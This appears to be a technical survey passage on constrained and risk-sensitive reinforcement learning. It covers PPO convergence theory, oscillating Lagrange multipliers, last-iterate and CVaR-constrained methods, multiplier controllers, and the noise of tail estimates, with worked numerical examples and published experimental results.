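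Training can lead a policy into such a region. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that give one complete response to each prompt and receive a reward for it. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the model gives them with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. An exact gradient step raises the score of the second response 3.6 times as much as that of the best one, because the model gives the second response eight times as often. The average reward rises, but the probability of the best response falls.

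Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. They construct a problem in which the starting model gives an optimal response with probability at least 1/6, yet plain policy-gradient ascent with exact gradients needs a number of steps exponential in $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ to come within $\epsilon$ of the best reward. Penalizing movement away from the starting model does not help.

### A global guarantee, with clipping inactive

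Their remedy is to penalise the KL divergence from the most recent policy instead, and to update this reference after every round. With penalty weight $\zeta$, the ideal new policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\zeta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. At $\zeta=1$, if one response has reward 1 and all others have reward 0, its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.94 in five rounds. The changes accumulate across rounds, but each one is limited, which keeps the inner problem easy.

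Huang and colleagues analyze a version of PPO without clipping, for softmax policies whose scores are linear in fixed features and rewards that are linear in the same features. They prove that it comes within $\epsilon$ of the best reward after about $C_0B^3/\epsilon^3$ gradient steps, up to logarithmic factors. Here $C_0$ is the average number of responses the starting model must generate to get an optimal one, and $B$ bounds the scale of the rewards.

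This guarantee also holds for a clipped version when the penalty keeps every probability ratio inside the clipping range, so clipping never takes effect. If clipping can take effect, Huang and colleagues still bound the number of samples, but they assume that the inner loop finds a near-maximum of the clipped objective. They do not analyse an optimiser for this step, because the objective has kinks at the clipping limits.

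The clipping range in that second result is also much wider than usual. With rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and $\zeta=R_{\max}$, it runs from 0.14 to 7.4. For the ideal new policy to fit between 0.8 and 1.2, the penalty would need to be about 11 times as strong, which would require about 11 times as many rounds.

This theory does not cover the robot tasks, because they involve many steps and continuous actions and because the PPO settings that Lee and colleagues list include no KL penalty. It does apply to the previous section's two-action problem, which involves a single decision, but even there a guarantee on the policy's value does not ensure that $\delta$ is small.

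### A nearly optimal policy with the wrong gradient

In that problem the Lagrangian is $q+\lambda(0.5-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of the costly action. At $\lambda=1.01$ it equals $0.505-0.01q$. The best policy never takes the costly action and scores 0.505, while one that always takes it scores 0.495, only 0.01 less.

The gradient for the multiplier is $0.5-q$, which is 0.5 under the best policy and $-0.5$ under the other. Using the other policy therefore gives a gradient error of 1, and the wrapper raises $\lambda$ when it should lower it. At $\lambda=1.001$, the loss in value is only 0.001, but the gradient error is still 1. In general, keeping the gradient error below $\delta$ requires a value error below $\delta\,|\lambda-1|$. No fixed accuracy is enough for all $\lambda$, and the requirement is strictest near $\lambda=1$, the value the multiplier should approach.

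PPO is also slow to correct this mistake. While $\lambda$ is below 1, training pushes $q$ towards 1. If $q$ has reached 0.99 when $\lambda$ rises to 1.01, the slope for a softmax policy is $0.99\times0.01\times0.01\approx0.0001$, which is small enough that the policy has practically converged by the standard of the stationarity theorems.

The same problem is worse for the threshold $t$, whose gradient depends on the fraction of steps with speed above $-t$. At $t=-0.7$ and $\beta=0.3$, a robot that always moves at 0.699 and one that always moves at 0.701 earn almost the same modified reward. But only the second robot exceeds 0.7, so the gradients for $t$ differ by $100\lambda/0.3\approx333\lambda$.

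For the multiplier alone, a wrong gradient does less harm than these numbers suggest. Let $D(\lambda)$ be the best Lagrangian value at $\lambda$ for a fixed threshold. If a policy is within $\epsilon$ of this value and gives the multiplier gradient $g$, then for every other multiplier $\lambda'$

$$D(\lambda') \ge D(\lambda)-\epsilon+g\,(\lambda'-\lambda),$$

because the policy's own Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$ and never exceeds $D$. Convex optimisation has long used such approximate gradients, and with small steps they still bring $D$ to within about $\epsilon$ of its minimum. An analysis along these lines would need only a small value error. It would cover the dual value and not the policy's violation of the constraint, however, and it would not extend to $t$, in which the problem is not convex.

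### From a small value error to a small δ

Lee and colleagues justify their assumption in three steps. They suppose that PPO's policy has a Lagrangian value within $\varepsilon_0$ of the maximum for every $t$ and $\lambda$. A Łojasiewicz inequality with constants $c$ and $\alpha$ then bounds the distance from PPO's parameters to the best ones by $c\,\varepsilon_0^\alpha$. If the sampled gradients for $t$ and $\lambda$ change by at most $\hat L$ times the change in $\theta$, the solver error is at most

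$$\delta = \hat L\,c\,\varepsilon_0^{\alpha}.$$

The argument works in the earlier example of a robot that picks a speed $x$, with reward $x-x^2/2$ and cost $x$. A speed at distance $d$ from the best one loses at least $d^2/2$ in value, so a value error of $\varepsilon_0$ implies $d\le\sqrt{2\varepsilon_0}$. Because the cost is $x$, the multiplier gradient is also off by $d$. A value error of 0.01 gives $\delta\approx0.14$, and reaching $\delta=0.01$ takes a value error of 0.00005. Since $\delta$ has to shrink like the square of the wrapper's target accuracy, the value error has to shrink like the fourth power.

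None of the three steps holds automatically. The results for PPO with general policies guarantee convergence only to stationary points, which does not bound $\varepsilon_0$. Lee and colleagues note that the inner problem is nonconvex and that one can expect only an approximate solution, but in their argument an approximate solution must have a value close to the global maximum.

The same constants $c$ and $\alpha$ must also work for all $t$ and $\lambda$. As noted earlier, the two-action problem has no such constants.

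The kink in the CVaR formula violates the last condition, as the robots at 0.699 and 0.701 show. Lee and colleagues suggest smoothing the utility function. If the smoothing spreads the kink over a speed range of 0.01, the gradient for $t$ changes by up to $100\lambda/(0.3\times0.01)\approx33{,}000\lambda$ per unit of speed. For $\lambda=1$, $c=1$, $\alpha=\frac12$ and a speed that changes one for one with $\theta$, even $\delta=1$ would require a value error of about $10^{-9}$. More smoothing loosens this requirement but changes the measure of risk.

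### One PPO cycle per round

The implementation updates $t$ and $\lambda$ after every PPO update, on rollouts of 2,048 steps, rather than solving the inner problem fully first. For comparison, the speed limits in the robot tasks come from ordinary PPO agents trained for 10 million steps, or about 4,900 such rollouts. If every round trained a policy for that long, a run of 15 million steps would end during the second round.

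Each round starts from the previous round's policy, though, and $t$ and $\lambda$ move slowly. With a step size of $5\times10^{-5}$ and a violation of 0.3, $\lambda$ changes by 0.0015 per round, and so does the best speed in the problem of choosing a speed. If one PPO cycle closes 10% of the distance to the best speed, the policy's lag settles at about 0.014. If it closes 1%, the lag is about 0.15. Slow outer steps can therefore replace a complete inner solve when the best policy changes gradually, but not in the two-action problem, where it jumps.

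This argument is about the relative speed of the updates, as in the older analysis by Chow and colleagues, and it is not part of the wrapper's theorem. The next section covers the separate theory for primal-dual methods that update the policy once per multiplier step.

Lee and colleagues reduce PPO's learning rate linearly over the run but keep the step sizes for $t$ and $\lambda$ constant, which makes it harder for the policy to keep up. If PPO closes a smaller share of the distance to the optimum per cycle as its learning rate falls, the lag grows towards the end of training, when the multiplier should be settling. A user can check for this by freezing $t$ and $\lambda$, continuing to train the policy, and seeing whether the estimated gradients change. A large change means the policy was lagging, but a small one does not rule out a policy that is stuck far from the optimum.

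## Oscillating multipliers and the choice of final policy

Slow outer steps help PPO keep up with the multiplier λ, but they do not make the policy and λ settle. λ rises while the policy breaks the limit, and the growing penalty makes the policy more cautious. λ is at its highest when the policy first meets the limit, so the policy becomes more cautious than it needs to be. λ then falls until the policy breaks the limit again.

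The two-action problem, with its limit of 0.5 on the expected cost, shows this cycle. Suppose that each round changes the probability $q$ of choosing the costly action $a$ over $b$ by $\eta(1-\lambda)$ and changes λ by $\eta(q-0.5)$. If training starts at $\lambda=1$ and $q=0.5+R$, then after $k$ rounds with a small step size $\eta$, approximately

$$q = 0.5 + R\cos(\eta k), \qquad \lambda = 1 + R\sin(\eta k).$$

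With $R=0.3$ and $\eta=0.01$, the cost swings from 0.8 to 0.2 and back every 628 rounds, and λ peaks at 1.3 as the cost falls back to the limit. The swings grow slowly, as they do for $f(x,y)=xy$.

### What an average hides

Over a full cycle the cost averages 0.5, exactly the limit, but half of the policies exceed the limit, by up to 0.3. Many convergence theorems for primal-dual methods apply only to such averages. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, object that averaging hides the oscillation, which matters most when safety is important.

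A mixture policy achieves the average by drawing one of the past policies at random before each episode. Lu and colleagues point out that this requires storing every policy. For a run as long as those of Lee and colleagues, that could mean thousands of networks. Lu and colleagues also point out that the mixture meets the limit only in expectation over the draw. Someone who draws once and keeps that policy may be left with the one whose cost is 0.8.

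Averaging the networks' parameters cannot replace mixing the policies, because it can change the expected cost. For example, two softmax policies with $q=0.99$ and $q=0.2$ have an average cost of 0.595, but averaging their action scores gives a policy with a cost of 0.83. With finitely many states, the earlier formula for averaged occupancy measures turns a mixture into a single policy with the same expected rewards, but it requires the visit frequencies of every past policy.

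A user could also test saved policies on fresh episodes and keep the best one that meets the limit. This works if training passes through good policies, as it does twice per cycle when $q$ circles. It fails if the solver jumps between always taking $a$ and always taking $b$, because the best saved policy that meets the limit then earns 0 when 0.5 is possible.

A mixture of policies can exceed a CVaR limit that each policy meets on its own, as with policies A and B earlier. The mixture does meet the limit if its policies satisfy the constraint on average at one common threshold $t$. Mixing policies from the end of training, after $t$ has settled, is therefore safer than mixing policies from the whole run.

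### Damping the cycle

A last-iterate guarantee applies to the final policy itself. Most methods that have one add regularisation to damp the cycle. In the two-action problem, suppose λ changes by $\eta(q-0.5-\mu\lambda)$ for some small $\mu>0$. Each round then multiplies the distance from the resting point by $\sqrt{1-\eta\mu+\eta^2}$, so the swings shrink only if $\eta<\mu$. Regularisation also moves the resting point to $q=0.5+\mu$, which exceeds the limit by $\mu$. At $\mu=0.01$ and the best step size, 0.005, halving the swings takes about 55,000 rounds. Keeping the violation small therefore requires weak regularisation, which in turn requires small steps and many rounds.

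Lu and colleagues regularise both sides. They add $\frac{\mu}{2}\lambda^2$ to the dual function and, to remove its kink, a bonus of $\tau$ times the policy's entropy to the Lagrangian. With one constraint, each round of their method consists of

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ e^{Q_k(s,a)/\tau}, \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \Pi_\Lambda\big[(1-\eta\mu)\lambda_k - \eta\,(V_1(\pi_{k+1})-c_1)\big].$$

$Q_k$ is the value of each action under the current policy for the combined reward $r_0+\lambda_k r_1$, including the entropy bonus. After the last round, the algorithm freezes $\lambda$, runs a few more policy updates and returns the resulting policy, which depends on the final $\lambda$ and very little on where the policy was in its cycle.

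The previous section argued informally that a policy can track a slowly moving λ without a full inner solve. Lu and colleagues prove it for this method. Let $\Phi_k$ measure how far the policy is from the best one for the current λ, in values and log-probabilities. With one policy update per round,

$$\Phi_{k+1} \le \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\left(\Phi_k + \frac{2\,|\lambda_{k+1}-\lambda_k|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right).$$

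At $\gamma=0.99$, each update is guaranteed to remove only 0.5% of the lag, and under the bound the lag can settle as high as about four million times the change in λ per round. The proof therefore uses a very small step size for λ, of order $\epsilon^4$. After about $\epsilon^{-5}$ policy-gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, the final policy is within order $\epsilon$ of the best reward and violates the constraint by at most order $\epsilon$.

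A better starting policy improves the rate. Close to the target, each update roughly squares the error in the log-probabilities. For $\gamma=0.99$ the squared error carries a factor of 99, so the argument works only once the error is below about 0.01. Lu and colleagues reach this threshold by solving the first inner problem accurately. With $K$ policy updates per round, the count then falls to about $\epsilon^{-(2+3/2^K)}$, which is $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ for $K=1$ and $\epsilon^{-2.75}$ for $K=2$. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the count by about 11 at the $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ rate and by 32 at the $\epsilon^{-5}$ rate. These results assume Slater's condition and exact action values. Errors in the estimated values add an error floor.

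### The bandit test and its limits

Lu and colleagues test the method on a bandit, a problem with a single decision. One action has reward 1 and the other has constraint reward 1. The constraint reward must average at least 0.7, so the best policy takes the first action 30% of the time. An older primal-dual method without regularisation kept oscillating over 1,000 rounds. The new method, with $\tau=\mu=0.01$, settled within 950 rounds and 50 final policy updates. At these settings, the point it converges to has a constraint reward of about 0.69, which is 0.01 below the required average.

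The bandit is an easy case for the new method. With only one decision, the action values do not depend on the policy, so a single update solves the inner problem exactly and the policy never lags. The bandit therefore tests the effect of regularisation but not tracking. Two grid worlds, with 21 and 25 states, do test tracking. Lu and colleagues tuned six methods by grid search on these, and theirs converged fastest and without oscillation.

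The theory covers tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every state and action, and log-linear policies, whose action scores are weighted sums of fixed features. For log-linear policies, the $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ rate requires features that can represent all action values to within order $\epsilon^4$, which is 0.0001 at $\epsilon=0.1$, up to constants. Lu and colleagues leave neural network policies, which learn their own features, and large control tasks to future work.

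### How the last-iterate results compare

Ding and colleagues also regularise both the policy and the multiplier, and update them with the same step size. Their policy update keeps every action's probability above a small minimum, so the gradients from the entropy term stay bounded. They analyse the case of one constraint and say the theory extends readily to several.

Their other method uses optimistic gradients, which extrapolate from the last two gradients to estimate the next one. In the circling example, a step along twice the current gradient minus the previous one shrinks the swings by a fraction of about $\eta^2/2$ per round, whereas plain steps enlarge them by the same fraction. The method uses no regularisation, so it adds no bias. ReLOAD (Moskovitz et al., 2023) is based on the same idea.

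The table follows the comparison by Lu and colleagues. Coverage means that an episode can start in any state, so it doesn't hold for a robot that always starts standing.

| Method | Policies | Gradient evaluations | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | tabular | $\epsilon^{-6}$ | coverage, minimum action probabilities |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | tabular | $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ | coverage, constants may be unbounded |
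| Ding and colleagues, regularised | log-linear | $\epsilon^{-6}$ | feature error of order $\epsilon^8$ |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | tabular | not specified | no rate |
| Montenegro and colleagues | tabular | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | coverage, constants may be unbounded |
| Montenegro and colleagues | general | $\epsilon^{-6}$ | coverage, non-degenerate policies |
| Lu and colleagues | tabular | $\epsilon^{-5}$, or $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ with a good start | small state spaces |
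| Lu and colleagues | log-linear | $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ | feature error of order $\epsilon^4$ |

The rates rest on different assumptions, so they are not all directly comparable. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Papini and colleagues, 2024) gives $\epsilon^{-2}$ for exact gradients and $\epsilon^{-6}$ for gradients estimated from samples. Comparing this $\epsilon^{-6}$ with the $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ of Lu and colleagues, which assumes nearly exact values, makes the newer method look better than it is.

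### Removing the multiplier instead of the policy

The method of Montenegro and colleagues, C-PG, regularises only the multiplier, with weight $\omega$. For a fixed policy, the best λ is then the violation divided by $\omega$. Putting this value back into the Lagrangian leaves an ordinary objective for the policy, the expected return minus

$$\frac{1}{2\omega}\,(\text{violation})^2.$$

In the two-action problem, the best $q$ is $0.5+\omega$. This objective has no kink because C-PG eliminates the multiplier λ. The wrapper of Lee and colleagues eliminates the policy instead, which leaves the dual function, and that function does have a kink. To eliminate the multiplier, C-PG moves it fast and the policy slowly. With exact gradients, λ jumps straight to its best value in each round.

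If the original problem's optimal multiplier is $\lambda^\star$ and training has reached accuracy $\epsilon$, the final policy's expected return is at most $\epsilon+\omega(\lambda^\star)^2/2$ below the optimum, and its expected violation is at most $4\epsilon+\omega\lambda^\star$. Montenegro and colleagues note that a user can remove the violation by tightening the limit beforehand by the second bound.

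The theorem depends on gradient domination, which requires that, for every allowed λ, a policy with a small gradient is close to optimal. In its simplest form, the gradient must be at least a constant times the remaining loss. For the softmax policy of the previous section, with probability $p$ of the better action, the gradient is $p(1-p)$ and the loss is $1-p$, so the constant can be at most $p$. If $p$ approaches zero during training, so does the constant, and the bound on the number of rounds grows without limit. This is the kind of unbounded constant mentioned in the table.

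The same requirement limits how far the theorem applies to neural networks. C-PG runs with any differentiable policy, but one sufficient condition for a weak form of gradient domination is that moving the parameters in any direction noticeably changes the action probabilities. Many networks violate this condition. For example, in a network with rectified linear units, doubling the weights into a unit (including its bias) and halving the weights out of it leaves the policy unchanged. Lu and colleagues note that the condition fails even for log-linear policies.

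Montenegro and colleagues also give a version of C-PG for constraints on CVaR, mean-variance and the probability of a high cost. For CVaR, it adds a gradient step for the threshold, as in the wrapper. They say that the convergence guarantees do not carry over in general, because the Lagrangian may no longer be smooth and gradient domination may fail. Gradient domination fails in the earlier example of a wrapper stuck at $t=1$ with the risky policy, where no small change improves the objective even though a much better policy exists. Their 2025 extension guarantees convergence to the best deterministic policy when the user trains with noise and switches it off at the end, again for limits on expected costs.

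### A convergence result for CVaR constraints

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, do handle risk constraints. Their algorithm, SRCPO, limits the CVaR, or any other spectral risk measure, of the total discounted cost. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of outcomes that gives more weight to worse ones. As in other return-based methods, the state includes the cost so far and the current discount.

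SRCPO trains a policy for each candidate threshold and has no oscillating multiplier. If a policy meets its constraints at that threshold, the update mainly raises the reward. Otherwise, it mainly lowers the violated costs. SRCPO also learns a probability distribution over the thresholds, called the sampler, to find the best one. Each policy's score is its expected reward minus a large penalty for violations, and every round multiplies the threshold's weight by the exponential of the step size times that score. With a step size of 1, a threshold whose policy scores 0.1 lower than the best has 0.7% of the best one's weight after 50 rounds.

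With finitely many states (including the added quantities), actions and thresholds, Kim and colleagues prove that the policies and the sampler converge to an optimum of the constrained problem. The algorithm returns the policy for a randomly drawn threshold, but in the limit it draws only thresholds whose policies are optimal and satisfy the constraints. Training for every threshold avoids the trap at $t=1$. However, the computation this search requires grows quickly with the number of constraints and thresholds, and the result for the sampler doesn't give a convergence rate.

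The experiments depart from the theorem by using neural networks, which take the thresholds as an input. Kim and colleagues also removed the accumulated cost from the inputs of the policy and the critic to make the comparison with other methods fair. With a limit on the CVaR at $\beta=0.25$ and five runs per task, SRCPO earned the highest reward among the methods that met the limits on every task, including walking robots with three constraints. They attribute this result to the optimality guarantee, which does not cover the networks they trained.

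None of these last-iterate results covers a neural policy under a CVaR constraint. Only Kim and colleagues' result covers CVaR constraints, and it is tabular. The general theorem of Montenegro and colleagues is the only one that could apply to neural policies, but it covers only expected costs and its conditions are hard to meet.

### Controllers for the multiplier

In practice, most people change the rule for λ and judge the result by experiment. The PID method that Stooke and colleagues proposed in 2020 borrows a standard controller from engineering. With $g_k$ for the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit in round $k$, it sets

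$$\lambda_k = \Big(K_P\,g_k + K_I\sum_{j\le k} g_j + K_D\,(g_k-g_{k-1})\Big)_+.$$

The sum is the ordinary multiplier. The first term responds to the current violation and the last term responds to its trend, so the penalty starts to ease before the policy reaches the limit. In the circling example, the first term damps the swings much as regularisation with $\mu=K_P$ would, but it does not move the resting point because it is zero when the violation is zero.

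Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, adapt another controller, active disturbance rejection control. Their rule replaces the fixed limit $d$ with a moving target $r$, which starts at the current cost and approaches $d$ smoothly. With $e$ for the cost minus this target, the multiplier is

$$\lambda = (k_p+\omega k_d)\,e + (k_d+\omega)\,\dot e + \omega k_p\int e\,dt - \ddot r.$$

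The dots denote rates of change, and $\omega$ is the gain of an observer that estimates unexplained changes in the cost. If the cost starts steady at 60, the limit is 25, and the target's speed setting is 0.1, the target falls to about 39 after 20 time units and about 26 after 50.

With a constant target, Zhang and colleagues' rule is a PID rule with the three gains written in terms of $k_p$, $k_d$ and $\omega$, although they present PID control as a special case of it. The rule adds a moving target and a procedure that adjusts $\omega$ during training. They tested it with PPO on two simulated driving tasks, with five runs each, and got the following results. The violation rate is the share of training during which the cost was over the limit.

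| Rule for λ | CarPush: violation rate | CarPush: mean cost | RacecarGoal: violation rate | RacecarGoal: mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient step | 68% | 43.4 | 81% | 54.2 |
| PID | 62% | 33.7 | 72% | 49.0 |
| Disturbance rejection | 42% | 29.2 | 47% | 30.1 |

The standard deviation of the violation rates across runs was 11 to 25 percentage points, so the small advantage of PID over the plain rule may be chance. In a separate test on RacecarGoal, the violation rate was 79% for PID, 65% for the full method without the moving target, and 33% for the full method, so most of the gain over PID came from the target.

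Settings other than $\omega$ still seem to need trial and error, although Zhang and colleagues say that their lower bound on $\omega$ removes the need for it. On RacecarGoal, the violation rate was 20% at $k_p=0.01$ and 70% at $k_p=1$. The new rule also improved final policies. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, PPO's violation rate after training was 14% with the new rule and 28% with PID, at nearly the same reward.

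The guarantees concern a simplified model in which the multiplier and a disturbance together determine how the cost accelerates. If the disturbance responds to the cost at a bounded rate, the cost stays near its target. The model does not include reward, so the theorem does not show that the policy performs well. The model also excludes abrupt switches like those the two-action problem produces with an exact solver.

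Zhang and colleagues also follow Stooke and colleagues in dividing the policy's objective by $1+\lambda$. This stops a large multiplier from causing very large policy steps. For a wrapper with a single critic, dividing the modified reward by $1+\lambda$ would also limit how much the critic's target grows with $\lambda$.

### Penalties that respond at once

An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty on the square of the violation. If the violation is $g$ and the penalty weight is $\rho$, the policy update weights cost by $\lambda+\rho g$, so it responds to a new violation before $\lambda$ changes. In the circling example, this damps the oscillations exactly as a proportional term with $K_P=\rho$ does.

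Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, use this for constraints that must hold from every starting state. Let $F(x)\le 0$ be the constraint for state $x$, where $F(x)$ could be the discounted number of future violations. Each state needs its own multiplier, so a neural network computes $\lambda(x)$. Ordinary gradient steps make such a network oscillate more than a single λ would, because raising the penalty in a dangerous state also raises it in safe states nearby. The method instead computes a target for each state,

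$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x) = \max\{\lambda(x)+\rho F(x),\ 0\},$$

and trains the network to match it. While violations remain large, $\rho$ grows up to a cap.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues use soft actor-critic, which learns from stored past data, instead of PPO. They report better safety and returns than existing methods, and steadier training. They criticise PID control for its extra settings and lack of guarantees, and say it often does no better than plain gradient steps.

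Under strong assumptions, the multipliers provably converge and any limit of the policies is optimal. Every policy update must find the exact minimum, the networks must represent all functions exactly, and the expected return must be concave in the policy. The two-step task in the previous section fails the last condition because its objective, $pq$, is not concave. An optimal multiplier may also not exist when the limit on violations is zero, because no policy can stay strictly below that limit. For example, when maximising $x$ subject to $x^2\le 0$, the dual value keeps improving as λ grows, so no finite λ is optimal.

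As described earlier, CSPO clips the reward and cost terms separately. This changes the policy step, so a user could combine it with any of these rules for λ.

A CVaR wrapper could also use these rules, with the estimated constraint term in place of $g$, but a poor starting threshold would then do more harm. At the initial threshold of the Hopper runs, a robot moving steadily at 0.7 appears to exceed the limit by 1.36, even though it is within the limit. The plain rule responds slowly to this false violation, which gives $t$ time to move. A proportional term or a squared penalty would penalize the robot immediately, so it makes sense to set the threshold to the observed quantile before turning either on.

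## Rare events in the data and results in experiments

Estimating a quantile or any other tail statistic requires enough bad outcomes to show where the tail begins. Suppose a wrapper limits the CVaR of whole episodes at $\beta=0.05$ and collects eight episodes per round. On average, 0.4 episodes per round belong to the worst 5%, and about two-thirds of rounds contain none.

An estimate from so few episodes is also too optimistic. The worst twentieth of eight episodes is less than one episode, so the estimated CVaR is the lowest return. If returns are uniform between 0 and 1, the lowest of eight averages 0.11, while the true CVaR is 0.025. The estimate is generally biased upward because the CVaR formula picks the threshold that gives the highest value on the sample.

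Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, analyse how the noise grows as the tail shrinks. They use the relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. Only a fraction $\beta$ of the $N$ episodes lies beyond the CVaR threshold, and the others contribute zero. The relative variance is therefore proportional to $1/(\beta N)$, both for the constraint and for its policy gradient. For the average excess over a fixed threshold, it equals

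$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{R}{\beta}-1\right),$$

where $R$ is the mean squared excess in the tail divided by the square of the mean excess there. If the excess has an exponential distribution, $R=2$. With eight episodes at $\beta=0.05$, the standard error is then 2.2 times the quantity itself. Reducing it to 10% takes 3,900 episodes, compared with about 570 at $\beta=0.3$.

Updating $t$ and $\lambda$ in small steps helps because errors from successive rounds partly cancel. Over 500 rounds of eight episodes each, about 200 episodes fall in the worst 5%. PPO benefits less from this averaging. A rollout of 2,048 steps holds about two full episodes of 1,000 steps, so nine rollouts in ten contain no episode from the worst 5%. In those rollouts, risky behaviour looks profitable because the rare large losses are missing.

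Per-step risk uses more of the data than per-episode risk. Even with discounted weights, a long episode at $\gamma=0.99$ counts as up to 199 equally weighted steps. If the steps were independent, eight episodes would supply about 80 tail steps at $\beta=0.05$, instead of 0.4 tail episodes. But if a robot stumbles in one episode out of 20 and each stumble lasts 50 steps, those 50 steps are a single event, and eight episodes contain no stumble about two times out of three. Per-step data help most with quantities that vary within every episode, such as the speed of a hopping robot over each hop.

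### Using the mean and variance instead of the tail

Tangri and Calliess avoid estimating the tail. Their aim is to keep the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a limit $d$ at or below $\beta$. Cantelli's inequality bounds this probability for any distribution with mean $m$ below $d$ and standard deviation $s$:

$$P(\text{cost} \ge d) \le \frac{s^2}{s^2+(d-m)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is at most $\beta$ when

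$$m + s\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\beta}-1} \le d.$$

At $\beta=0.02$ the square root is 7, so the mean cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. For a normal distribution, about two would be enough. No bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter, because a cost that is $d$ with probability 0.02 and 0 otherwise meets the condition with equality. The condition is also stricter than a CVaR limit of $d$ at the same $\beta$.

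The benefit of this caution is that every episode with a nonzero cost adds information. If a fraction $f$ of episodes has some cost, the relative variance is proportional to $1/(fN)$. For energy use, $f$ is 1 and the noise no longer grows as $\beta$ shrinks, but for collisions $f$ may itself be tiny.

Even when every episode has a cost, estimating the mean squared cost can be almost as noisy as counting rare episodes directly. Suppose an ordinary episode costs 1 and one in a hundred costs 100. The rare episodes then supply 99% of the mean squared cost, and its estimate has a relative variance of about $97/N$, compared with $99/N$ for the direct count. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the costs are not too uneven. The method therefore works when the spread of ordinary outcomes helps predict the rare ones.

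The method, called Canary, splits the squared total cost into one term per step, $c_\tau^2+2y_\tau c_\tau$, where $c_\tau$ is the cost at step $\tau$ and $y_\tau$ is the total cost before it. Canary adds this running total to the state, as the return-based wrappers do, but it extends Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) rather than being a wrapper. CPO limits the size of each policy change and solves for the best change that meets the constraints. If no allowed change meets them, Canary reduces the violation first.

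A wrapper could use the same constraint, because

$$s = \min_{y,\;z>0}\ \tfrac12\left(z + \tfrac{1}{z}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{cost}-y)^2\big]\right).$$

For fixed $y$ and $z$ this is an ordinary expectation, so two outer variables would replace $t$. Tangri and Calliess did not test this version.

The experiments compared Canary with four methods on three tasks at $\beta=0.02$, with 30 runs each. EcoAnt is a four-legged robot with a limited battery, PointGoal is a navigation task with hazards, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy tiles. CPO limits the frequency of violations directly, CVaR-CPO limits the CVaR, and CPPO adds a tail penalty to PPO's policy loss. Each table cell gives the probability of exceeding the cost limit, the share of runs that kept that probability at or below 2%, and the reward, all for the second half of training.

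| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%, 100%, 81 | 1.1%, 87%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 87%, 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8%, 0%, 123 | 1.5%, 87%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 53%, 0.93 |
| CPO | 3.0%, 0%, 203 | 6.0%, 0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 7%, 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8%, 3%, 48 | 4.5%, 47%, 7.3 | 35.4%, 0%, 1.0 |
| PPO | 69.4%, 0%, 1321 | 51.2%, 0%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 0%, 1.0 |

Canary was the most reliable method, with a tie on PointGoal, but it gave up a lot of reward. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, no run settled at a policy that met the Cantelli constraint, which requires the mean cost to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. The gap was typically 6.1 standard deviations on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. Most runs still stayed within 2% because Cantelli's inequality has slack.

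The large margin has some justification, however. A normal distribution with the EcoAnt mean and variance would exceed the limit about once in a billion episodes, but the actual rate was two million times higher.

CPPO's results matter most for wrappers, since CPPO is the only one of these methods that combines PPO with a CVaR penalty. On IcyLake, Tangri and Calliess tried 12 settings, and the violation probability stayed between 32% and 37% in all of them, even with the multiplier at its cap. They conclude that the penalty gave no usable gradient and that CPPO behaved like unconstrained PPO. On EcoAnt, strengthening the response to violations reduced their probability to about twice the limit, but strengthening it further made training unstable. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain these results, since CPPO was the only method whose settings they searched for.

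### No credit outside the tail

More data do not always help, because the CVaR objective has flat regions. Suppose a maze gives a return of −100 when time runs out and −10 when the agent finds the exit. The CVaR at $\beta=0.1$ is −100 whether half of the episodes run out of time or only a quarter do. It starts to rise only when fewer than a tenth run out of time. Until then, the gradient is zero with any number of samples, because every episode in the tail has a return exactly at the threshold.

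*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes this problem and a related one that earlier researchers named "blindness to success". A CVaR gradient discards the best fraction $1-\beta$ of episodes, so the agent learns little from successful ones.

A threshold above the true quantile restores the signal. At $t=-10$, every failure in the maze falls 90 below the threshold, so any reduction in failures improves the objective. Return capping, a 2025 method, does this by capping returns at the quantile that the best policy would have, but the user has to know or estimate that quantile.

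Luo and Delage keep the objective and change how they estimate its gradient. The CVaR is the average of all quantiles below $\beta$, so for any weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Z) = (1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Z) + \frac{\omega}{\beta}\int_0^\beta q_u(Z)\,du,$$

where $q_u(Z)$ is the quantile at level $u$. The first term uses the ordinary CVaR gradient. The second uses a critic that predicts many quantiles of the future return in each state, and every transition helps to train it.

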